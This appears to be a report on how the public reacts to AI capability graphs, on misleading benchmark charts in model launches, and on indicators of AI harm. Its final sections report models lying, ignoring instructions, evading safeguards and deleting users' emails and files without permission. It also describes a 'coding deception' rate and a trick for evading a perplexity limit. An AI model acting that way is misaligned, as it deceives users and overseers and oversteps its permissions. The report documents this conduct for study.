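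*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how to cheat such a limit. Suppose a model assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, so it would pass any minimum set on loss while remaining extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

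Larsen and colleagues are more worried about overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in place. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year while a limit stops models from advancing, after a year a company could use the same chips to train a model that would previously have needed six times the compute. If the limit ended, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump. They still favour the proposal because a temporary delay gives researchers time, and because companies could add further limits after agreeing to the first.

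Other people would limit the inputs to research instead of its outputs. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest on safety and on serving customers. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their capabilities research, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that sometimes includes harmless work over one that misses real capabilities research.

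## Does repeated progress dull its own effect?

Most new frontier models set a record on at least one capability graph, and people may react less to the tenth record than to the first. This could happen in three ways, which writers often treat as a single effect. People might decide that the latest feat never required intelligence (the AI effect). They might get used to the new level of ability and stop noticing it (a shifting baseline). Or they might stop believing those who raise the alarm (warning fatigue). Each would produce different results in opinion polls.

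### Whatever machines haven't done yet

The computer scientist Larry Tesler described the AI effect in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler gives his actual words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about human pride rather than a research field. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

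Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, described an "odd paradox" in which a program that works becomes part of some other field, and AI researchers keep only the problems they haven't solved. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text were once central problems in AI, and most people now think of them as ordinary software. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and understood nothing.

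AI progress in mathematics has been open to the same dismissal from the start. In 1956 a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and found a shorter proof than the book's for one of them. Today's models solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. People can discount both results by saying that a proof is only the manipulation of symbols.

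Redefining intelligence can also be a fair correction. Chess looked like a good test because people who play it well can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it superbly and do nothing else, so critics had good reason to drop chess as a test. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, but that they could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Early researchers had misjudged which abilities were hard for machines. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has changed its view of what intelligence is. They doubt that benchmark curves can settle whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only the result of larger budgets.

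A critic who denies that a result shows intelligence is correcting a mistake if they said in advance what would count and stuck to it, but is probably protecting a conclusion if they pick a new test after every result. This dispute mostly doesn't matter for a warning about danger, because a program that breaks into a hospital's network by trying a million combinations does the same damage as one that understands the network.

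The AI effect predicts that each record will bring a burst of interest followed by dismissal, so that concern never builds up. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) provides some evidence about the dismissal. It compares how people rated AI against humans in 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as a person, not better. The public is slowly acknowledging the progress, though Gallup didn't ask whether these tasks take intelligence.

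### A moving idea of normal

The best measurement of a shifting baseline comes from a study of weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) examined how long unusual temperatures stay unusual to the people who live with them. They collected 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million people, posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to find the tweets about weather and checked 6,000 tweets by hand.

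The researchers compared the number of weather tweets in each county each week with how far the temperature was from the local average for that week in 1981–1990. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties and seasons. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. But when a county had been unusually cold in the same week for more than five years running, the cold no longer produced extra tweets. The effect of unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate was less precise.

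From these results, Moore and colleagues worked out what people were treating as normal:

normal temperature this year = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

Here T₂ is the temperature in the same week two years ago, T₃ is the temperature in that week three years ago, and so on. The weights *w* add up to 1. Only the years from two to eight years ago have any weight, and the period from two to four years ago counts the most.

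A baseline like this can hide a very large change. If temperatures rise steadily, the gap that people notice is

noticed gap = yearly rise × average age of the baseline

If a place warms by 0.05°C a year, it is 4°C warmer after 80 years. But if people judge the weather against a baseline that is four years old on average, it never seems more than 0.2°C warmer than normal, which is less than the usual variation from one year to the next. Moore and colleagues applied their own baseline to 40 climate simulations with high emissions. On average, 26% of the years in this century seemed cooler than normal.

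People still minded the weather after they stopped mentioning it. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets unrelated to weather, and found that extreme temperatures made them more negative even after five to ten years of exposure. They call this pattern a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

If people judge AI in the same way, steady progress should produce a steady reaction, not a shrinking one. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, someone whose idea of a normal chatbot is always a year out of date would see a 14-point gap this year and another next year, however capable the models become. The reaction would fade only if progress slowed down, and it would grow if progress sped up.

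Findings about weather may not apply to software. People feel the temperature without looking at a graph, and they may update their idea of a normal chatbot in months instead of years. Moore and colleagues also suspect that storms, floods and fires are harder to get used to than average temperatures. If the same is true of AI, people may get used to a capability curve more easily than to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

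People seem to have got used to today's AI but not to how fast it improves. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, both now and a decade from now.

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
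| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |

Differences of two or three points could be chance, so for the first three tasks the public as a whole expects almost no change in ten years. People who expect so little change will keep being surprised. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

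### Alarms without a disaster

Emergency planners worry about crying wolf. Someone who has sat in a basement through several tornado warnings without a tornado may stay upstairs for the next one. This can be a reasonable response. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that 60% of his warnings come true, or an alarmist, with 10%. Each time a warning fails,

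new odds that he is reliable = old odds × (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.1)

so the odds fall by more than half. After three failures, the chance that he is reliable has dropped from 50% to 8%, and the chance that his next warning comes true has dropped from 35% to 14%.

Quiet outcomes are weaker evidence against a forecaster when the risks he warns of are small. If the disasters that a reliable forecaster warns of happen 5% of the time, and those that an alarmist warns of happen 0.5% of the time, then three warnings without a disaster lower the chance that a forecaster is reliable only from 50% to 47%. Many AI warnings are of this kind, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of a chance above 10% of disaster within a decade. But a listener who remembers that estimate as "AI will kill us all by 2036" will think it was wrong if 2036 passes without a disaster.

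AI has already had something like a false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears that it would be misused, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics place today's warnings in a much longer line of predicted catastrophes that never came. The senior Democrat who dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 made a similar point about credibility.

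The sceptics have a good argument against anyone who gives a date and claims near-certainty. It is weaker against warnings of extinction in general, because every one on record would have failed whether the risks had been large or small. Nobody would be left to record one that came true. A warning that prevents a disaster can also look false afterwards. If governments had acted on the ozone forecasts in 1974 and the hole had never opened, many people would have concluded that the chemists had exaggerated.

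Forecasts of AI capability have been much more accurate than forecasts of catastrophe, and several of their errors were in predicting too little progress. People who distinguish between the two kinds of forecast could therefore trust the graphs more each year, but those who take every new record as another warning of disaster will trust them less. For this second group, warning fatigue predicts that concern will fall as AI sets new records and no disaster follows, and that each new warning will have less effect than the last.

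### Three years of polls

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare, but a few pollsters have repeated the same question since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs reports the answers from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports those from June 2025.

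| Answer | 2023 | Later low | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% (August) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April) | 36% (late 2024) | 43% (June 2025) |

The levels aren't comparable, because wording affects answers and many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. YouGov also recruits from a panel that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out such polls because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew Research Center found 3% when asking the same question of a randomly recruited panel. If the bias stays about the same across surveys,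 it affects the level more than the trend.

The best time horizon grew roughly 180-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, yet concern was about as common in 2026 as in 2023. These figures do not fit simple habituation, in which each record worries people less than the one before. A shifting baseline would produce roughly the flat line that Pew Research Center found. A coarse survey question would too, since someone who goes from slightly worried to terrified gives the same answer both times.

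The declines in the other two series may reflect warning fatigue, but if so, it was temporary. Concern about extinction fell by ten points in the year and a half after April 2023, while AI improved and no catastrophe came. It recovered most of the loss within about six months, and Gallup's measure rebounded a year later. Both recoveries came before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, so that incident can't explain them.

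Using AI more hasn't made people less worried about it either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question changed slightly. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society. In Gallup's surveys, the share of this age group who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

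The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was little changed after Coxon's resignation, the most widely read AI warning of the year. Quinnipiac University's poll later that month put it at 53%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55% in March, up 11 points from a year earlier. In the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single reading can't show whether that was a rise.

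### What else could move the numbers

Politics seems to matter more than any of the three mechanisms. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups were exposed to the same new records and warnings, so a general tendency to get used to progress can't explain why only liberals became more worried. People probably followed the views of politicians and commentators they trust.

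Even where concern rose, the polls can't show that graphs caused it. The largest jump in Pew Research Center's series, from 38% to 52%, came between December 2022 and August 2023, more than a year before METR published its graph. ChatGPT was new then, and millions of people were trying it.

Many people also worry about things that capability curves don't measure. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. The behavioural scientist Caroline Orr Bueno, quoted by Newswav, thinks most people are far more concerned about their pay and utility bills than about "skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

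Polls also measure what people say when asked, which isn't the same as what is on their minds. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

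This resembles what Moore and colleagues found on Twitter, where people kept suffering in the heat after they stopped talking about it. The resemblance may be superficial, because nobody knows whether these voters used to rank AI higher. They may never have thought their vote could affect it. Support for action is high when a pollster suggests it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

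## How do misleading launch charts affect trust?

AI companies publish their own graphs when they release a model, usually bar charts that compare its test scores with those of older models. These launch charts also serve as advertisements, and several have been wrong or misleading. Specialists have mocked the worst ones, but there is little sign that the wider public noticed. Nobody seems to have tested whether bad company charts make people doubt independent graphs such as METR's.

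### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. About five minutes in, it showed a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model gets a program's code and a description of a real problem and has to write a fix. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with extended reasoning and 52.8% without it. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% and 30.8%.

The bars in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch chart did not match their numbers. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) notes that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. According to Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* (2025), it was nearly twice as tall as o3's. Someone who glanced at the chart would have thought GPT-5 was far ahead of o3, when its lead was 5.8 points.

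Another chart, half an hour into the livestream, showed how often models misled the user about the result when OpenAI gave them impossible coding tasks. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes how the chart put this "coding deception" rate at 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but made o3's bar about three times as tall. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the error had been in the label, not the bars.

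The SWE-bench bars made GPT-5 look better than it was, but the deception label made it look worse than the model it replaced. This is good reason to believe the mistakes were accidents, because a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to triple the deception rate shown for its own model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him explaining that people had been working late and were very tired. Several writers had joked that GPT-5 must have drawn the charts itself, but Altman blamed human error.

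OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the video still shows the originals. Some news reports of the correction were also wrong. The original label gave GPT-5 a deception rate three times the true one, yet Tech.co writes that the charts made the model seem better at avoiding deception than it was.

The corrected SWE-bench chart then started a separate argument about which tasks OpenAI had counted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) notes that the company used only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, just behind GPT-5, and PC Gamer reports that some observers wondered whether OpenAI had left out a few unfavorable tasks to get the higher score.

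OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the 23 missing tasks and explains that their solutions did not reliably pass on the company's computers. That is a legitimate reason to leave them out, but GPT-5's lead over Claude was so small that including them could have erased it. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks. On the full set, it would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 and 76.1% if it had solved them all. It would have needed to solve at least 16 of them to stay ahead of Claude.

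### When every number is correct

Misdrawn bars are fairly easy to catch if the scores appear beside them. But a chart can mislead even when the scores and the drawing are both correct.

A launch chart can mislead by cutting off the bottom of the axis. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the axis on its SWE-bench Verified chart ran from 70% to 82%. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces the six scores. The table compares the height of each bar with Opus 4.5's, first on Anthropic's axis and then on one that starts at zero.

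| Model | Score | Height relative to Opus 4.5, axis from 70% | Height relative to Opus 4.5, axis from 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | 72% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 66% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 58% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 57% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 41% | 92% |

Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* called this a "chart crime" and redrew it with a full axis. Anthropic had a partial defence, because small gains matter more as scores approach 100%. Opus 4.5 failed a quarter fewer tasks than Opus 4.1, which is hard to see when the bars start at zero. A chart of failure rates would have shown the improvement without cutting the axis. Showing the margin of error would also have helped. With 500 tasks, a score near 80% is uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction, which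 is more than Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A company can also test its own model under better conditions than its rival's. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google showed Gemini's 90.0% beside 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. It noted in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models had used different prompting techniques. GPT-4 had seen five example questions before it answered, while Gemini had written out its reasoning and Google had drawn on 32 attempts at each question.

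Google's technical report compared Gemini and GPT-4 under both methods, and The Decoder noticed that Gemini won only with the more complex one. When both models got five examples, Gemini scored 83.7%, according to patrickvonplaten in the forum thread *Gemini vs. GPT4*. GPT-4 and the human experts both scored higher.

xAI did something similar with Grok 3 in February 2025. To report its highest scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it had the model try each problem 64 times and counted the most common answer. A model that gets a problem right on only 40% of its tries can earn full marks this way, as long as no single wrong answer comes up more often. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee objected to comparing these results with o3-mini's score, which did not rely on 64 tries.

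| Comparison | Scores in the announcement | Scores with similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 (MMLU) | 90.0% and 86.4% | 83.7% and 86.4% |
| Grok 3 and o3-mini (AIME 2025) | 93.3% and 86.6% | 77.3% and 86.6% |
| Grok 3 mini and o3-mini (AIME 2025) | 90.8% and 86.6% | 82% and 86.6% |

The winner changes in all three rows. *Grok 3 Scales Up* points out that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini on three other tests, so xAI may not have needed the extra tries.

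Customers sometimes get a different model from the one that was tested. In April 2025, Epoch AI found that o3 did worse on FrontierMath than OpenAI had originally stated, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The ARC Prize Foundation said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before launch, and that every released version used less computing power.

A simpler way to mislead is to leave out rivals. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's post for developers compare GPT-5 with seven other models, all from OpenAI. They show GPT-5 beating o3 by almost six points on SWE-bench Verified but omit Claude Opus 4.1, which was 0.4 points behind GPT-5. The post's text also highlights the most flattering part of τ2-bench, a benchmark in which models handle customer service. On the telecoms tasks it features, GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 58.2%. On the airline tasks, which appear only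 in a table at the end, GPT-5 scored 62.6% and o3 64.8%.

### Picking the best of 27

The hardest kind of selection to detect happens before anyone draws a chart. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

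so a model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of its contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised a company's top score by about 100 points.

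Part of that gain can be luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If a company publishes only that rating, the result is real, but people who don't see the other 26 will overestimate the model. Chatbot Arena also did not guarantee that developers could use the version on its leaderboard, and Meta promoted the score of a Llama 4 version that was unavailable to them.

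The large companies also received more data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got less than a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller company that had submitted its own models. They disclose this conflict of interest in the paper, and it doesn't account for the 27 versions.

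Singh and colleagues proposed that the site publish every score permanently, limit private versions to perhaps three at a time, and treat all developers equally when it chooses which models to show and which to remove. These rules would apply to only one leaderboard, and no common standard for launch charts seems to have followed. A useful standard could be short, requiring companies to state how many tasks and attempts a score covers, how many versions they tested, and what the best rival scored under the same conditions.

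Without a standard, companies still choose their own methods. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 chart for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 compared a result from an adapted setup with older results obtained without that setup. Earlier that year, Anthropic replaced a chart after releasing Claude Sonnet 5. The original plotted cost against scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and showed Sonnet 5 behind Claude Opus 4.8. According to Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, the replacement made Sonnet 5 look as if it could catch up with enough spending. Anthropic said the original had not followed the company's standard method and had understated the model's performance.

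Anthropic published the change openly, and its explanation may well be true. But a company has more reason to look for errors in a chart that makes its product look bad. If it finds only the errors that lower its scores, its published scores will drift upwards even when every correction is honest.

Some companies publish results that don't favour them. xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 had a table of ten benchmarks with the best score on each in bold, and seven of the ten bold scores were rivals'. In *The table was honest* (2026), Onyx Digital Intelligence admitted that it had expected a marketing exercise with a favourable chart and some cherry-picking.

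### How far a cut-off axis shifts judgment

Psychologists have closely studied only one of these practices, cutting off the axis. In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) ran three online experiments with 40, 32 and 25 people. Participants saw dozens of charts with two or three values and rated how large or fast the change seemed, from one to five. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points. The effect was about the same for line charts and bar charts, although many chart design guides are stricter about bars.

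In the second experiment, some charts had a visible break in the axis and the bars, or bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design clearly reduced the exaggeration. In the third, people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the difference. They estimated the change about as accurately with a cut-off axis as without one, but still rated it as more severe when the axis was cut off. So printing the scores above the bars, as Anthropic did, probably doesn't cancel the impression the bars give.

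*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that cut-off axes made differences look larger to 83.5% of the people in its five studies. The effect persisted even after people learned about cut-off axes. Doctoral students in quantitative fields were also susceptible, though slightly less so than humanities students when neither group was warned. AI researchers who laugh at a cut-off chart may therefore still overestimate the difference it shows.

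Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, asked people for estimates instead of impressions, and their results are more reassuring. People judged the gap between two bars equally well with or without a cut-off axis. They got worse at comparing percentage growth mainly when the cut reversed which growth looked larger. For example, if one company's score rises from 60 to 72 (20%) and another's from 50 to 59 (18%), the first has grown faster. But on an axis that starts at 40, the first company's bar grows by 60% and the second's by 90%, so the second company seems to have improved faster.

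The best evidence on corrections comes from Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues (2022), in *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*. They showed 441 Americans pairs of bars that differed by 10% to 20% and asked them to rate the size of the difference from 0 to 100. Participants then saw one of four corrections: an accurate chart, a visual cue, a written tip about reading the axis, or a warning that the chart might deceive them.

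On average, the corrections lowered ratings of the misleading charts by 12 points. When people saw the original charts again a week later, they still rated them six points lower than at first. The accurate chart was the most effective correction initially, but after a week all four had similar effects. Trilogy AI's redrawn chart was therefore a better immediate response than a complaint alone would have been.

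The corrections protected people much less against new charts. Before the corrections, people rated misleading charts about 32 points higher than others rated accurate charts of the same data. Afterwards, the gap for new charts was 28 points, both immediately and a week later. A warning about one company's chart might therefore reduce the misleading effect of the next one by only an eighth.

### Ridicule and public trust

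People who work with AI or with data noticed the GPT-5 charts immediately. Ege Erdil, who helped measure algorithmic progress in language models, wrote on X that a screenshot from the livestream "has to be among the worst chart crimes of the century". FlowingData said that a botched chart is a bad way to promote the accuracy of a tool that people need to trust. PC Gamer called it "thoroughly unnerving" that everyone's safety might depend on the people who made these charts.

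PC Gamer made a more serious point than the jokes did, which is that a company also relies on tests it ran and reported itself when it tells regulators its most advanced model is safe. Its staff checked a slide about deception so carelessly that they presented a number three times too high. But a livestream put together overnight is weak evidence about work that a separate safety team does over months.

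Other critics regard capability announcements as marketing even when the charts are accurate. Specht and Karpf's complaint about safety warnings applies more directly to launch charts, which are made to win customers. That motive is a good reason to check a score with an independent test, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

Public trust in businesses' use of AI rose while specialists were complaining about Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Llama 4. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly went from about a fifth in 2023 to just under a third in spring 2025. The question covers businesses of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to what people think of OpenAI or Google.

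The GPT-5 launch came after that survey. The closest measures from before and after the launch are of concern about AI, not trust. Over the following year, concern barely changed in Pew Research Center's polls and rose in Gallup's, but so much else happened that nobody can attribute any of the rise to the charts. For instance, local opposition to data centres grew, and far more people probably knew about that than about a chart in the launch livestream.

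Disappointment with GPT-5 had causes other than the launch charts. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes complaints about the model's cost and performance, and notes that it fell short of rivals on some independent tests of abstract reasoning. So a user who trusted OpenAI less by the end of August 2025 might never have seen the charts.

### From company charts to independent ones

Distrust could spread most easily among people who can't tell who made a graph. Suppose a reader believes that one AI chart in five shows twice the real improvement. Shown a gain of 10 points, she should expect the true gain to average 9. If she comes to believe after a scandal that half of all charts do this, she should expect 7.5. When a screenshot doesn't show whether a graph came from OpenAI or METR, she will discount both by the same amount.

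Wijnker and colleagues found that after people saw corrections to misleading charts, they also gave lower ratings to the differences in accurate charts. The corrections may have made people suspicious of honest charts. But everyone in the experiment got some kind of correction, so the ratings may have fallen because people had seen many charts by then. The charts were also about health and the environment and came from no named company, so the result is weak evidence about whether a company's reputation affects an independent group's.

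Independent groups have ties to the companies too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and in January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about this. METR's unpaid assessment of Anthropic used free tokens and was published with redactions. People who learn of such ties may conclude that these groups are helping the companies with their marketing, and those who already distrust the companies could cite either case as a reason to ignore the graphs.

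Misleading company charts might instead lead people to rely on independent ones. Epoch AI's test of o3 disagreed with OpenAI's figure, and publishing an unwelcome result gives readers a reason to believe a group's other results. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by showing people either a misleading launch chart or a corrected one, then showing them METR's graph with or without its source and asking how much they trust METR's graph. No published study appears to have done this.

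Launch charts usually exaggerate progress, so people who stop believing any of them may conclude that AI is barely improving. Independent measurements are a better check on progress. For example, METR's time horizons show that GPT-5 was a real improvement on o3, even though the bars in OpenAI's launch chart were badly drawn.

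## Which measures of harm could be shown beside the capability curve?

Even an independent capability curve doesn't show whether AI is hurting anyone. A publisher could print beside it a second graph of a harm indicator, meaning a measure of damage, incidents, dangerous behaviour or failed safeguards. Several organisations already publish such measures, but their recent figures have moved in different directions, partly because they count very different things.

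### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news story, and editors group all the stories about one event as a single incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts more incidents than the AI Incident Database. According to AI News, the monitor uses a broader, automated process and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026. The database recorded fewer in all of 2025. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the monitor's six-month average was 326.

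These totals combine events that have little in common. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts data from the AI Incident Database and gives two examples, a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons' use of AI to monitor inmates' calls. Neither involved a model acting against the people running it. The database's editors also keep adding incidents from past years, so the latest bar on the chart is probably the least complete.

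Automation brings other problems. In March 2026 the OECD's monitor logged a news article about a study as a single incident, with an AI-written summary, under the heading *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). That one entry covered nearly 700 cases of misbehaviour that the study had found.

### More harm, more use or more reporting

A count of incidents can rise for three reasons, which multiply:

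reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share reported

In the invented example below, people give AI agents ten times as much work in the second year. The agents become safer, and journalists become more interested in their failures.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1 million | 10 million | ×10 |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 500 | ×5 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% | ×2 |
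| Reported incidents | 20 | 200 | ×10 |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 20 | 20 | no change |
| Harmful incidents per million tasks | 100 | 50 | halved |

A newspaper chart of reported incidents would show a tenfold rise. The number of reported incidents per task is flat, and it falls after also correcting for changes in reporting.

Something like this may be happening in the real counts. HaystackID cites the AI Index's finding that 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose by about half between 2024 and 2026. Growth in use could therefore explain much of the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's count. Nobody outside the companies can properly calculate incidents per task, because the companies rarely publish how many tasks their models perform.

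The rate per task isn't always the better number. It is the one to look at when deciding whether to let an agent handle your email. But five times as many people were harmed in the second year of the example, and they gain nothing from the improved rate. The total matters even more for a disaster that only has to happen once. If each task has a chance *r* of causing one, then over *n* tasks

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

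If each task has a one in ten billion chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm across a billion tasks is about 10%. If the chance per task then halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, the overall chance rises to 39%.

### Misbehaviour in everyday use

The study that the OECD's monitor logged tries to count a narrower kind of event. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, carried it out with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers collected 183,420 transcripts of chatbot conversations and coding-agent sessions that people had shared on X. They looked for cases in which models lied, ignored instructions or evaded safeguards, and found 698 between October 2025 and March 2026. Some agents had deleted emails and files without permission.

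The monthly number of cases grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour grew only 1.7-fold. This comparison is a sensible check on reporting, since the two should have grown at about the same rate if more discussion alone explained the rise in cases. Relative to posts, cases grew 2.9-fold. But people were also using agents more, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

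The count reached a new high in July 2026. AInauten's *Immer mehr Vorfälle, in denen AI der Kontrolle entgleitet*, a German summary of a news report, gives more than 300 cases for that month, almost twice as many as in June. The figure comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which also monitors posts on X. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and people who had just read about a rogue AI were probably more likely to notice odd behaviour in their own AI and post about it.

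Such a count includes only misbehaviour that users noticed. If models became better at hiding what they do, the number of posts could fall while the problem got worse.

AI companies can look at everything their models produce, not just what users choose to share. Anthropic reported misbehaviour as a share of the model's outputs in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the technical document that accompanies a model. According to hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, fewer than 0.01% of outputs involved getting around a restriction, and fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million, were clearly dishonest. At that second limit, a model that produces a billion outputs a day could produce up to 2,000 clearly dishonest ones.

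These figures have a proper denominator, which the counts from X lack. They still depend on how much the company's monitoring catches, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

### One event, four totals

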